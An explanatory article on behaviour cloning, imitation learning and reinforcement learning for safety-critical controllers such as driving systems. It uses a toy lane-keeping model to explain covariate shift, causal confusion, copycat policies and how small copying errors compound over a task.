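# Behaviour cloning, imitation learning and reinforcement learning in safety-critical control

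## Controllers learned from demonstrations and from rewards

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly reads the sensors and sets what the machine does next, such as how far a car's wheels turn, how long a spacecraft's thruster fires, or how much insulin a pump releases. Engineers can write a controller by hand, but this gets hard when the input is something like a camera image, because they must work out what matters in the image and how it should translate into motor commands. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents learning from data as the alternative.

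A controller can learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a human or an algorithm doing the task well, or from a reward, which is a number that scores what the machine does at each step. Imitation learning uses demonstrations. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observation. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to improve the controller by trial and error. A cloned controller can make small errors that build on one another until it reaches situations the recordings never covered. A controller trained on a reward can score highly and still behave in a way nobody wanted, because the reward left something out.

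### The control loop

At each step of a control task, the machine is in some state, meaning all the quantities that affect what can happen next. For a car, these include the position, heading and speed of the car and of everyone else on the road. The controller receives an observation and takes an action, and the machine moves to a new state. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action. Physics fixes the dynamics, usually with some randomness, so textbooks write them as the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in a task, and a rollout or trajectory is one run from start to finish.

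The University of Washington robotics lecture *Imitation Learning* illustrates these terms with a robot arm that has to put a kettle in a sink. The state is the camera images and joint readings, the actions are the joint torques or velocities, and the reward indicates success or failure.

Strictly speaking, camera images are observations, not states. A state, by definition, contains everything about the past that bears on the future, while an observation often omits some of it. For example, a single frame shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast she is walking. Santana suggests giving the policy several recent observations or using a network with memory, though neither fully makes up for missing information. Formulas generally use s for the policy's input in either case, and the difference matters only when the observation omits something important.

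The last ingredient is a measure of how well things are going. Reinforcement learning researchers usually write a reward, which should be high, and control engineers a cost, which should be low. One is the other with the sign reversed. What counts is the total over the whole task, the return, so an action that looks good now can be a poor choice if it leads somewhere bad. Many methods also discount the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

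G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, but it can be a problem in safety work because it shrinks the penalties for later harm. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a collision fifty steps ahead counts for about half a per cent of the penalty for a collision now.

### The lane example

A small steering problem will serve for every method. A car drives along a straight lane, and its state is one number, x, its offset from the lane centre in metres. Positive values lie on one side and negative values on the other. The action u is the sideways correction that the controller makes in one step, also in metres. The dynamics are

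x_next = 1.2x + u.

If the controller does nothing, u is zero and the offset grows by a fifth at every step. This is like driving on a road with a rounded crown, where the surface slopes away more steeply the farther the car is from the middle. After t steps the offset is 1.2 to the power t times its starting value, so it doubles roughly every four steps. A car that starts 10 centimetres off centre is 62 centimetres off after ten steps and 3.8 metres off after twenty, which is about the width of a lane. A car at exactly zero would stay there, but any gust or bump would start the offset growing.

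The demonstrator steers by the rule u = -1.0x. Putting this into the dynamics gives

x_next = 1.2x - 1.0x = 0.2x,

so each offset shrinks to a fifth at the next step. A car that starts half a metre off centre is 10 centimetres off after one step, then 2 centimetres, then 4 millimetres.

Other rules of the same form, u = -kx, multiply the offset by 1.2 - k at each step, so the offset shrinks only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2. Below that range the correction is too weak to overcome the drift, and above it the car overshoots the centre and ends up farther away than it started. At k = 1.2 the car would return to the centre in one step, so the demonstrator drives well but corrects a little gently. The example gives the demonstrator's rule but no reward.

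### The states a policy visits

In control, each action affects the next input, so the policy partly determines the data it has to handle. In ordinary machine learning, such as classifying photographs, the examples exist before the model does, and its predictions don't affect which example comes next.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write this down as follows. Run a policy π many times and note which states turn up at step t. Their frequencies form a distribution, d_t. Averaging over the whole horizon gives the distribution of states that the policy visits:

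d_π = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T.

If C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, the expected total cost of running the policy is

J(π) = T × E[C(s, π(s))], with s drawn from d_π.

The cost of a policy therefore depends on its actions in the states that it reaches itself. The distribution of these states, d_π, usually cannot be calculated in advance because the dynamics are complicated and partly unknown, so finding it requires running the policy and observing which states it visits.

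In the lane example, two fixed rules take the car through different states from the same starting offset of half a metre. The demonstrator passes through 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.004 metres, so its recordings contain almost only small offsets. A sluggish rule, u = -0.1x, multiplies the offset by 1.1 each time and passes through 0.5, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.67 metres. The two have no state in common apart from the starting point, although the car and the road are the same. This difference is called covariate shift when one set of states comes from the training data and the other from the learned policy.

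### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The two ways to test a policy, open-loop and closed-loop, use different states. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded states and measures how far each action is from the demonstrator's. The policy's errors do not affect the next state, because it is already recorded. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls a simulator or the real machine, so each action changes the next observation.

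Under the sluggish rule, the car leaves the lane in the closed-loop test, even though the rule's errors on the demonstrator's recording shrink quickly. They are 45 centimetres at the first state, then 9, then 1.8, then less than half a centimetre, so the average error falls as the recording gets longer.

Driving research uses both open-loop and closed-loop scores. According to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, open-loop scores typically measure the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, while closed-loop scores count things like route completion, collisions and broken traffic rules. Guan and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two first to their different distributions of states, but there are other causes. Open-loop scores often penalise good alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side,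 and usually leave out how other drivers would have reacted. A weakness of closed-loop scores is that they depend on the simulator and on the low-level controller that carries out the plan.

Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM, for example, scores a planned path against recorded traffic that does not respond to the car. Open-loop tests on recorded data are fast and repeatable, but *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) says their power to predict closed-loop driving remains questionable. Closed-loop tests are the relevant ones for safety claims, but they can cause damage if they are run on real roads.

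### What makes control safety-critical

In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), Knight gives the usual definition of safety-critical systems as those whose failure might endanger human life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. His examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear power. For learned controllers, the main concern is physical harm, which three features of these settings make hard to prevent through learning or testing.

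Dangerous events are rare in the data, which slows learning. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that in safety-critical perception tasks common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Training changes a network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that improves the objective, and estimates that direction by averaging over a batch of examples. If dangerous examples make up a fraction p of the data and ordinary ones contribute nothing to the gradient on average, the ordinary ones still add noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this estimate is at least 1/p times that of an estimate that sets every ordinary example's contribution to zero. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a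 million times as large.

The proof also assumes that the typical size of an example's contribution is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous, an assumption Liu and Feng expect to hold best early in training. The exact factor deserves less weight than the direction of the effect. The argument applies to both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. It also implies that a system has less to learn from as it gets safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events.

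The rarity of failures also makes testing difficult. Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating an autonomous vehicle's safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Knight mentions the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong and was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent, realistic demands in a row without a failure. Knight considers verification by testing impossible for systems that must be even more dependable.

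Many failures are also irreversible. In the lane equation, a large enough correction can undo any offset, because the equation has no kerb, no oncoming traffic and no limit on how hard the car can steer. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a different toy problem, Cliff, in which one wrong action leads to a state that no later action can leave. If a policy makes this mistake at the first step with probability ε, and every step after it costs 1, the expected cost is roughly ε times the horizon. A real task can contain both recoverable and unrecoverable states. For example, a car can usually correct a 30-centimetre drift but cannot undo a collision with a barrier.

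Finally, reinforcement learning can cause harm during training, because it learns by trial and error, and errors on a physical robot can break hardware. *SafeExplorer* (2026) proposes a method to reduce such damage, using a recovery controller that takes over near the edge of a safe region. All of its experiments ran in simulation, and the recovery controller can itself fail. Training in simulation is the usual way to avoid the damage, but it introduces a simulator gap, the difference between the simulator and the real system. For a patient's treatment or a reactor, a policy that is still learning may have no acceptable place to practise except a simulator.

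### The methods

The methods differ in what they require. Recordings may be easy or hard to obtain, and a demonstrator may or may not be available to answer questions during training. The table lists each method's requirements; "act" means acting in a simulator or in the real system.

| Method | Data needed | Must the learner act during training? | Must someone write a reward? | What training recovers |
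|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded observations with the demonstrator's actions | No | No | The demonstrator's actions on the recorded states |
| DAgger | Recordings, plus the demonstrator's labels for new states | Yes | No | The demonstrator's actions on the states the learner reaches |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recordings | Usually, to turn the inferred reward into a policy | No | A reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal |
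| Adversarial imitation | Recordings | Yes | No | Behaviour on the learner's own states that resembles the demonstrator's |
| Reinforcement learning | None in advance; trials produce it | Yes | Yes | A policy that approaches an optimum of the stated reward |
| Offline reinforcement learning | A fixed log of states, actions and rewards | No | Yes | The best policy for the stated reward that the log can support |

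Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the demonstrator gives the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger needs no reward, but it needs a demonstrator who stays available and a place where a half-trained policy can act. In the course notes *Imitation Learning*, Shurui Liu warns that this may be unsafe or expensive where the current policy's actions can cause damage.

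Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, so people don't have to write one. The learner must then use that reward to train a controller, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the method assumes the learner can interact with the environment for this final round of reinforcement learning. Adversarial imitation trains a policy alongside a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the demonstrator's, and training continues until the classifier no longer can. Swamy and colleagues classify the best-known method of this kind as needing access to the environment but no further answers from the demonstrator.

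The choice of method often depends on whether demonstrations, rewards or new trials are easiest to supply. *Swarm Behavior Cloning* (2024) recommends imitation where demonstrating the behaviour is easier than designing a reward for it. Driving is a plausible example, since most adults can drive but few could write down everything that makes driving good. Offline reinforcement learning suits cases where a log already exists and its outcomes are easy to score, but new trials are not possible. Like behaviour cloning, it has the advantage that the learner need not act on the real system until training is over, but this also means that the learner cannot observe the results of its own actions during training.

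## What behaviour cloning copies

Behaviour cloning treats control as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples to predict outputs from inputs. An engineer records pairs of observations and actions, chooses a loss that measures the difference between predicted and recorded actions, adjusts a neural network's parameters until the loss is low, and connects the network to the steering or the motors. The network often drives well, but its predictions can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and its worst errors can occur where they do the most damage.

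### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), one of the first neural networks to steer a real vehicle, drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) trained the original version on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes because real images covering enough conditions were hard to collect. The program that generated the scenes also supplied the correct turn for each. The network took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and it had 45 steering outputs, each representing a different curvature. On new artificial scenes, it came within two outputs of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

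A human driver later replaced the scene generator. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a smaller network with 960 input pixels, five hidden units (the values computed between input and output) and 30 steering outputs. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer used each camera image as the input and the person's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes, the network could steer the van on its own at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

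Pomerleau anticipated two problems with copying a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there. And on a long straight road, the network gets so many similar images that it loses the ability to take bends. To supply the missing recoveries, he shifted every image sideways in software, seven times to each side in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering target to match. To keep the training data varied, he kept a set of 200 scenes and, with each new frame, replaced the ten that the network already predicted best and five chosen at random. The random replacements removed moments when the driver had briefly steered the wrong way, which would otherwise have piled up in the set because the network could not fit them.

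The shifted images serve as extra demonstrations that no driver gave. They work for lane keeping because simple geometry gives the right steering for a car half a metre to the left, but no such formula gives the right response to a child running into the road.

Driving research still uses this method, with much larger networks. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the development from ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2 to systems that also learn intermediate tasks, such as predicting what other road users will do, and then to generative models. Cloning is appealing partly because it can use data from large fleets of human-driven cars, as *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) points out. Robot arms learn from demonstrations in a similar way.

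### The loss

With N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ, cloning looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

Σ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N.

The loss ℓ determines what the network converges to, given enough data and a flexible enough network. Squared error, (prediction − action)², leads to the mean of the demonstrator's actions for a given observation. Absolute error leads to the median. Codevilla and colleagues used absolute error because it correlates better with driving performance. Log-loss, −log π_θ(a | o), applies when the network outputs probabilities instead of a single action. It leads to the whole distribution of the demonstrator's actions, if the network can represent it. For a network that can only output a bell curve of fixed width, log-loss reduces to squared error.

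In the lane example, one run of the demonstrator gives the pairs (0.5, −0.5), (0.1, −0.1), (0.02, −0.02) and (0.004, −0.004). Fitting the rule u = −kx by squared error gives

k = −Σxu / Σx² = 1.0,

which is exactly the demonstrator's rule. The fit depends almost entirely on the first pair, however, because each pair counts in proportion to x² and the first has 96% of the total. Suppose the demonstrator slips at the first step and corrects by 45 centimetres instead of 50. The car then passes through 0.5, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.006 metres, and the fitted k drops to 0.91. The clone still returns to the centre, but each step leaves 29% of the offset instead of 20%.

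### Several correct actions

Trouble starts when the demonstrators do different things in the same situation. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane. Half the demonstrators pass it at −1 and half at +1. The expected squared error of a prediction u is

½(u + 1)² + ½(u − 1)² = u² + 1.

The mean squared error is smallest at u = 0, which drives the car into the obstacle. A clone that always passes on the same side is safe but has an error of 2, twice that of the clone that crashes. Using absolute error doesn't help much, because every prediction between −1 and +1 has the same error, so training doesn't favour either side over the middle. With a 60–40 split in favour of +1, the median, which minimises absolute error, moves to +1, while the mean, which minimises squared error, only moves to 0.2.

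ALVINN's steering outputs can avoid this problem. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activity over its 30 outputs, centred on the driver's steering direction. The network still averages, but it averages scores for each direction instead of the directions themselves. If half the drivers go left and half go right, the average target is two hills of half the height, one on each side. To pick a direction, the van's computer found the highest output and calculated the centre of mass of the hill around it, so the other hill had no effect.

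Some disagreements disappear when the network gets more information. At a junction, drivers turn left or right depending on where they are going. Codevilla and colleagues therefore give the network a command such as "take the next right" along with the camera image. The command doesn't specify which side of an obstacle to pass, though.

Generative policies learn a distribution over actions and draw a sample from it. The diffusion model is a common type. During training, the engineer adds a random amount of noise to a demonstrated action, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the observation. To choose an action, the controller starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the noisy action as

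x = √ᾱ · u + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where u is the demonstrated action, ε is random noise, and ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases.

The training loss is still squared error, so the network still averages, but only over the actions that could have produced the noisy value it is given. For the obstacle, the best guess of the original action is tanh(√ᾱ · x / (1 − ᾱ)), where x is the noisy value and tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. For a noisy value of 0.5, the best guess is 0.17 when the noise is heavy (ᾱ = 0.1) and 0.98 when most of the noise is gone (ᾱ = 0.8). As the noise decreases, the sample moves to one side, and hardly any samples end near zero.

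Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues tested this on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. A network that output a single action scored 67.45, and replacing that output with one diffusion sample raised the score to 70.14. Drawing several candidates and choosing the one closest, on average, to the others raised it to 77.90, so most of the gain came from how the controller chose among samples. This selection rule sensibly favours whichever side has more candidates, but if they split evenly between left and right, a single stray candidate in the middle has the smallest average distance and is chosen.

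The controller also draws a new action at every step so that the car can react quickly, but this means it could in principle pick left at one step and right at the next. Diffusion Policy, the robotics method it builds on, generates short sequences of actions (action chunking), which should make such switching less likely.

### Limits set by the demonstrator

Even a perfect generative clone reproduces only how often the demonstrator takes each action given an observation, and only in the states the demonstrator visits. In other states the network still outputs an action, but the recordings don't constrain it. The recordings also omit what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and what would have happened after a different action.

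Mean squared error doesn't weight errors by the harm they cause. A one-metre error in one frame out of a million adds 0.000001 square metres to the loss, while a harmless one-centimetre error in every frame adds 0.0001, a hundred times as much. Training can therefore lower the loss more by reducing small errors in ordinary driving than by correcting the one frame in which someone might die. This problem is in addition to the noisy gradient from rare events that Liu and Feng described.

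Codevilla and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop when there was no threat and often ran out of time. The cloning loss has no term that distinguishes these failures, although they are very different for a passenger.

A clone also copies its demonstrator's habits. The demonstrator in Codevilla and colleagues' study was a program that drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h in turns and never changed lanes or overtook, so its clones had no examples of overtaking to copy. The clones also reacted better to cars whose model and colour were common in the training data.

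More demonstrations help only if they add variety. Codevilla and colleagues compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations and got the best results in most conditions from 10 hours. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since all the data came from one small simulated town and the extra hours mostly repeated ordinary driving. Their best model finished 97% of its trips in an empty town but only 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90% and 24%.

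Xu and colleagues propose scoring each recorded scene by its risk, its rarity and the model's uncertainty about it, so that training concentrates on the valuable scenes. This is a reasonable response to the shortage of recorded emergencies, but someone has to define risk, so the information about harm comes from the people who select the data, not from the demonstrator.

A clone can be better than its demonstrator, as two cases from the lane example show. In the first, the demonstrator steers by u = −1.0x plus a random tremor of about 10 centimetres, so the car wanders around the centre by about the same amount. A clone fitted to enough of this data learns u = −1.0x without the tremor, because the tremor averages to zero, and it brings the car to rest at the centre.

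The other counterexample has two demonstrators. One corrects too gently, with k = 1.0, and each step leaves the car on the same side of the centre with a fifth of its offset. The other corrects too strongly, with k = 1.4, and each step leaves the car equally far off on the opposite side. If both contribute equally, minimising squared error gives k = 1.2, and the clone returns to the centre in a single step, which neither demonstrator can do.

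Both improvements depend on mistakes that cancel out. If the demonstrators had used k = 0.8 and k = 1.0, the clone would have performed better than one and worse than the other. With the obstacle, the same averaging causes the crash. Because the recordings contain no scores, the engineer needs a test, a reward or knowledge of the task to find out whether the average of the demonstrated actions is an improvement or a disaster.

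### Cloning a numerical controller

The demonstrator can also be an algorithm that is too slow to run on the machine. Model predictive control is the standard example. It uses a model of the dynamics to search for the lowest-cost sequence of future actions that respects limits such as maximum steering. It applies the first action, then searches again from the new state. Engineers can run the search offline for many states, record the results and train a network to predict them. The network then needs only a quick calculation on board. Spacecraft guidance is one application, and networks that approximate large precomputed tables for aircraft collision avoidance use a similar approach.

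A very short-sighted version is enough for the lane example. It looks one step ahead and minimises

x_next² + 0.2u².

Substituting 1.2x + u for x_next and setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2x / 1.2 = −1.0x. This is the demonstrator's rule, so the lane demonstrator could have been such a controller.

The engineer can query a numerical demonstrator as often as needed and about any state, including ones that would be dangerous to reach with a human at the wheel. This largely removes the need for techniques like shifted images. Because the cost function is known, the engineer can also give more weight to errors that matter more, which recordings of a human do not allow.

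Small errors can still matter a great deal near the limits. Suppose the car can correct by at most 30 centimetres per step. The controller then applies u = −x for small offsets and 30 centimetres toward the centre for larger ones. Beyond an offset of 1.5 metres, the drift exceeds the largest correction, so the car cannot recover. At 1.45 metres, a full correction moves the car to 1.44, and it slowly recovers. A clone that corrects by 28 centimetres instead moves it to 1.46, and the offset keeps growing. The same two-centimetre error would hardly be noticeable near the lane centre. The original controller also enforces its steering limit exactly, but a network only approximates that limit, so the network's output may need clipping or a separate check.

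Querying a demonstrator can also take a lot of computation. Codevilla and colleagues used a program that combined a route planner with a simple feedback controller, and producing more than 400 hours of driving with it took over 200 GPU-days, mostly for realistic simulation. The program also had an advantage over its clones because it read the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians from the simulator, while the clones received one camera image, the car's speed and the route command.

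### Hidden information

Information that the demonstrator has and the learner lacks can spoil a clone even when the demonstrations are flawless. Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the car sideways by w metres at every step, and w differs from run to run:

x_next = 1.2x + u + w.

The demonstrator can feel the wind w and steers by u = −x − w, which cancels it. A clone that receives only the offset x learns u = −x, because the wind averages to zero over the runs. With a wind of 10 centimetres per step, the car settles 12.5 centimetres off centre. More recordings of the same kind would not change this, because they would not include the wind either.

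The usual remedy is to give the network some history, and here the last offset and the last correction contain enough to work out the wind. Unfortunately there are two ways to do it:

- Compare the car's motion with what the dynamics predict: w = x_now − 1.2x_before − u_before.
- Look at how much the demonstrator corrected beyond the offset: w = −(u_before + x_before).

Both formulas give the right answer in the recordings, so a clone can use either and have zero training error. When the clone drives, the formulas give different results. A clone that uses the car's motion calculates the wind after one step and cancels it. A clone that uses the previous correction now takes its own correction as input, rather than a recorded one. It made that correction before it had any information about the wind, so the formula gives w = 0. The same thing happens at every later step, and the car stays 12.5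 centimetres off centre.

In statistics, a confounder is a hidden cause that makes two variables move together. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) applies this idea to a driver who brakes for a hazard. The hazard causes both the braking and the brake light on the dashboard, so the two appear together in the recordings, and a model trained on them can learn to use the light as a cue to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the same account.

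The remedy depends on whether the learner can observe the real cause of the driver's action. If the hazard is visible in the image, training only has to make the network rely on it. But if the driver reacted to a siren and the car has no microphone, the recordings contain no correct cue, so the car needs another sensor.

### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, made the brake light the standard example. Imagine two identical networks. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the network with it brakes only when the brake light is already on. Extra information has made the clone worse.

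*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes the fault in terms of interventions. A correct policy has to predict what the demonstrator would do if someone set the inputs by hand. Putting a pedestrian in front of the car would make a driver brake, but switching on the brake light would not. Ordinary recordings contain no such interventions. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem either, because the brake light is also on when the driver brakes in those.

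To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The comparison networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but they received random noise instead of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original images in the Atari games.

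All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But those given the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, they had lower prediction error but scored lower when they played.

Adding the answer to the previous question is an artificial way to cause trouble, so the evidence from ordinary inputs matters more. de Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving networks in the video game GTA V with and without the car's own past positions. History improved prediction and made the driving worse on every measure:

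| Inputs | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot (the standard deviation with history was 5.72), so the exact ratio is unreliable. A network with more inputs can also do worse for reasons other than a false cue, but a false cue would produce this combination of better prediction and worse driving.

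As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose searching for the inputs that the demonstrator used. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by letting candidate policies act and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the demonstrator about states where the candidates disagree. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so the search scores each input separately instead of trying every combination. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct inputs within tens of trial runs.

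This remedy is risky in safety-critical work because it means letting candidate policies control the system, and some of them are wrong by design. Asking the demonstrator is safer, but it did not work on the Atari games. The search also requires each input to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the MountainCar inputs, the results got worse.

### Inertia and copied actions

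Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault that they call the inertia problem. A car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped in the next frame, so a clone can learn that low speed means "do not accelerate". It then stops too often and has difficulty starting again. As they added training data, a larger share of trips failed because the car had made no attempt to move for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit.

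As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues made the network also predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the image-processing part of the network to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or a traffic light, so the policy relies less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% in empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It barely changed in regular traffic (54% to 56%), and some cars still failed to start moving.

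*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such cases to one shortcut, repeating the previous action. In its example, also a traffic light, the demonstrator brakes for a long time and then accelerates, so a policy that repeats the last action is wrong only at the step when the light turns green. Over 300 frames it would be 99.7% accurate, but the car would never move. Removing the previous action from the inputs is not enough, because two consecutive images usually reveal it.

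Wen and colleagues looked for this shortcut in six simulated robots. Each clone received two successive readings of the joint positions, without velocities. The researchers trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from that policy's nine previous actions alone. On all six robots, the network predicted the clones more accurately than the demonstrators. Its error was about 8 times lower on Hopper and 38 times lower on Humanoid, a simulated human body. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some Half-Cheetah robots never started moving.

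Their remedy trains a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, while the clone learns features that make this impossible. The adversary also gets the current action, so the clone has no incentive to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry overall. The rewards for four of the robots were:

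| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one reading | 275 | 363 | −38 | 587 |
| Clone, two readings | 293 | 592 | 820 | 565 |
| Clone, two readings, with the remedy | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 | 671 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 | 4,963 |

History helped three of these four clones even with the shortcut present, so a clone with this fault does not always perform worse when given more information. The fault can instead keep a policy that looks like an improvement from performing as well as it could. On Hopper, the adversary alone increased the prediction error on test data about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.0095, but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. An engineer who chose between these clones by prediction error would have picked the one with the lower reward.

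Wen and colleagues did not get a significant improvement with camera images, which is a serious limitation for driving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports success with images in the CARLA driving simulator. Part of the network learns to predict how the action changes from one step to the next. Copying the previous action cannot predict this, because it implies no change. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats inertia, copying and causal confusion as names for the same fault. That is accurate for policies that exploit past actions, but causal confusion also includes reliance on other cues, such as a brake light.

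A simpler remedy is to hide the suspicious input during part of the training. Pomerleau did this in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. The two are almost always equal, so he fed in random values early in training to keep the network from copying the input to the output. Bansal and colleagues later removed the car's past positions from half of their training examples. Hiding inputs requires knowing which ones are misleading, and it can remove useful information. On Wen and colleagues' robots, where the past action was spread over many inputs, randomly dropping the earlier reading did worse on five of the six tasks than plain cloning with two readings.

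### Wrong cues in current driving models

Larger networks and generative policies have not removed the problem. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites Diffusion Planner, a generative driving model whose score in closed-loop tests fell by nearly 10 percentage points when it received additional measurements of the car's own state. A diffusion model can represent both options when an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, but it learns from the same recordings as any other clone and can pick up the same false cues.

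The usual tests can hide this. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) note that a small network that relies on the car's own motion can beat elaborate driving models on recorded data, since most cars continue roughly as before. Their benchmark takes one second of real motion from the Waymo Open Dataset and assigns new destinations to it, so the car may now need to turn left, turn right or change lanes after the same past motion. A planner that only extends the past motion does badly. They report that adding reinforcement learning made their planner safer and more adaptable than imitation alone.

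Canevaro and colleagues found that measurements of the car's own state helped their policy, which was trained to drive close to the recorded human path in a simulator, while the same kind of input hurt planners that learned only from recordings. They suggest that closed-loop training helps a policy learn how the car's motion actually relates to good decisions. The lane example supports this reading. The clone that inferred the wind from its previous correction had a perfect score on the recordings, and its mistake appeared only when the previous correction was its own. These results all concern driving and do not show how common the fault is in large robot models.

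## How small copying errors grow over time

A clone that has learned the right cues still makes small errors, and each error changes the states it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. Later work found that the error grows exponentially in some systems, and that under some conditions a longer task does no extra harm. The growth depends largely on whether the machine damps or amplifies errors, and on whether the demonstrations include any recoveries from errors.

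### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs 0 if all is well and 1 if it is not. On states from the demonstrator's own runs, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case it never recovers from its first error, because the recordings contain nothing like the states that follow. A first error at step t then costs 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 in total. The probability that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

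ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

If the clone instead recovers from every error at once, each error costs 1 and the total is εT. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two results are 5.05 and 0.1. (The first is slightly too high, because a first error can only happen once. The exact figure is 4.89.)

The general bound makes no assumption about what happens after an error. It needs only a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and an average error rate of ε on the demonstrator's states:

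J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π is the clone and π* the demonstrator. To see why it holds for a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same state, imagine both of them facing the same random events. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, and after that the clone can lose at most 1 per step. The factor of one half is gone because ε is now an average, so all the errors could fall on the first step, where each one costs T.

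Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this quadratic growth can occur in problems with only three states. They also measure how recoverable mistakes are in a task by the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately. DAgger's guarantee improves when this number is small. A policy trained by plain behaviour cloning doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because it has to make the recovery itself.

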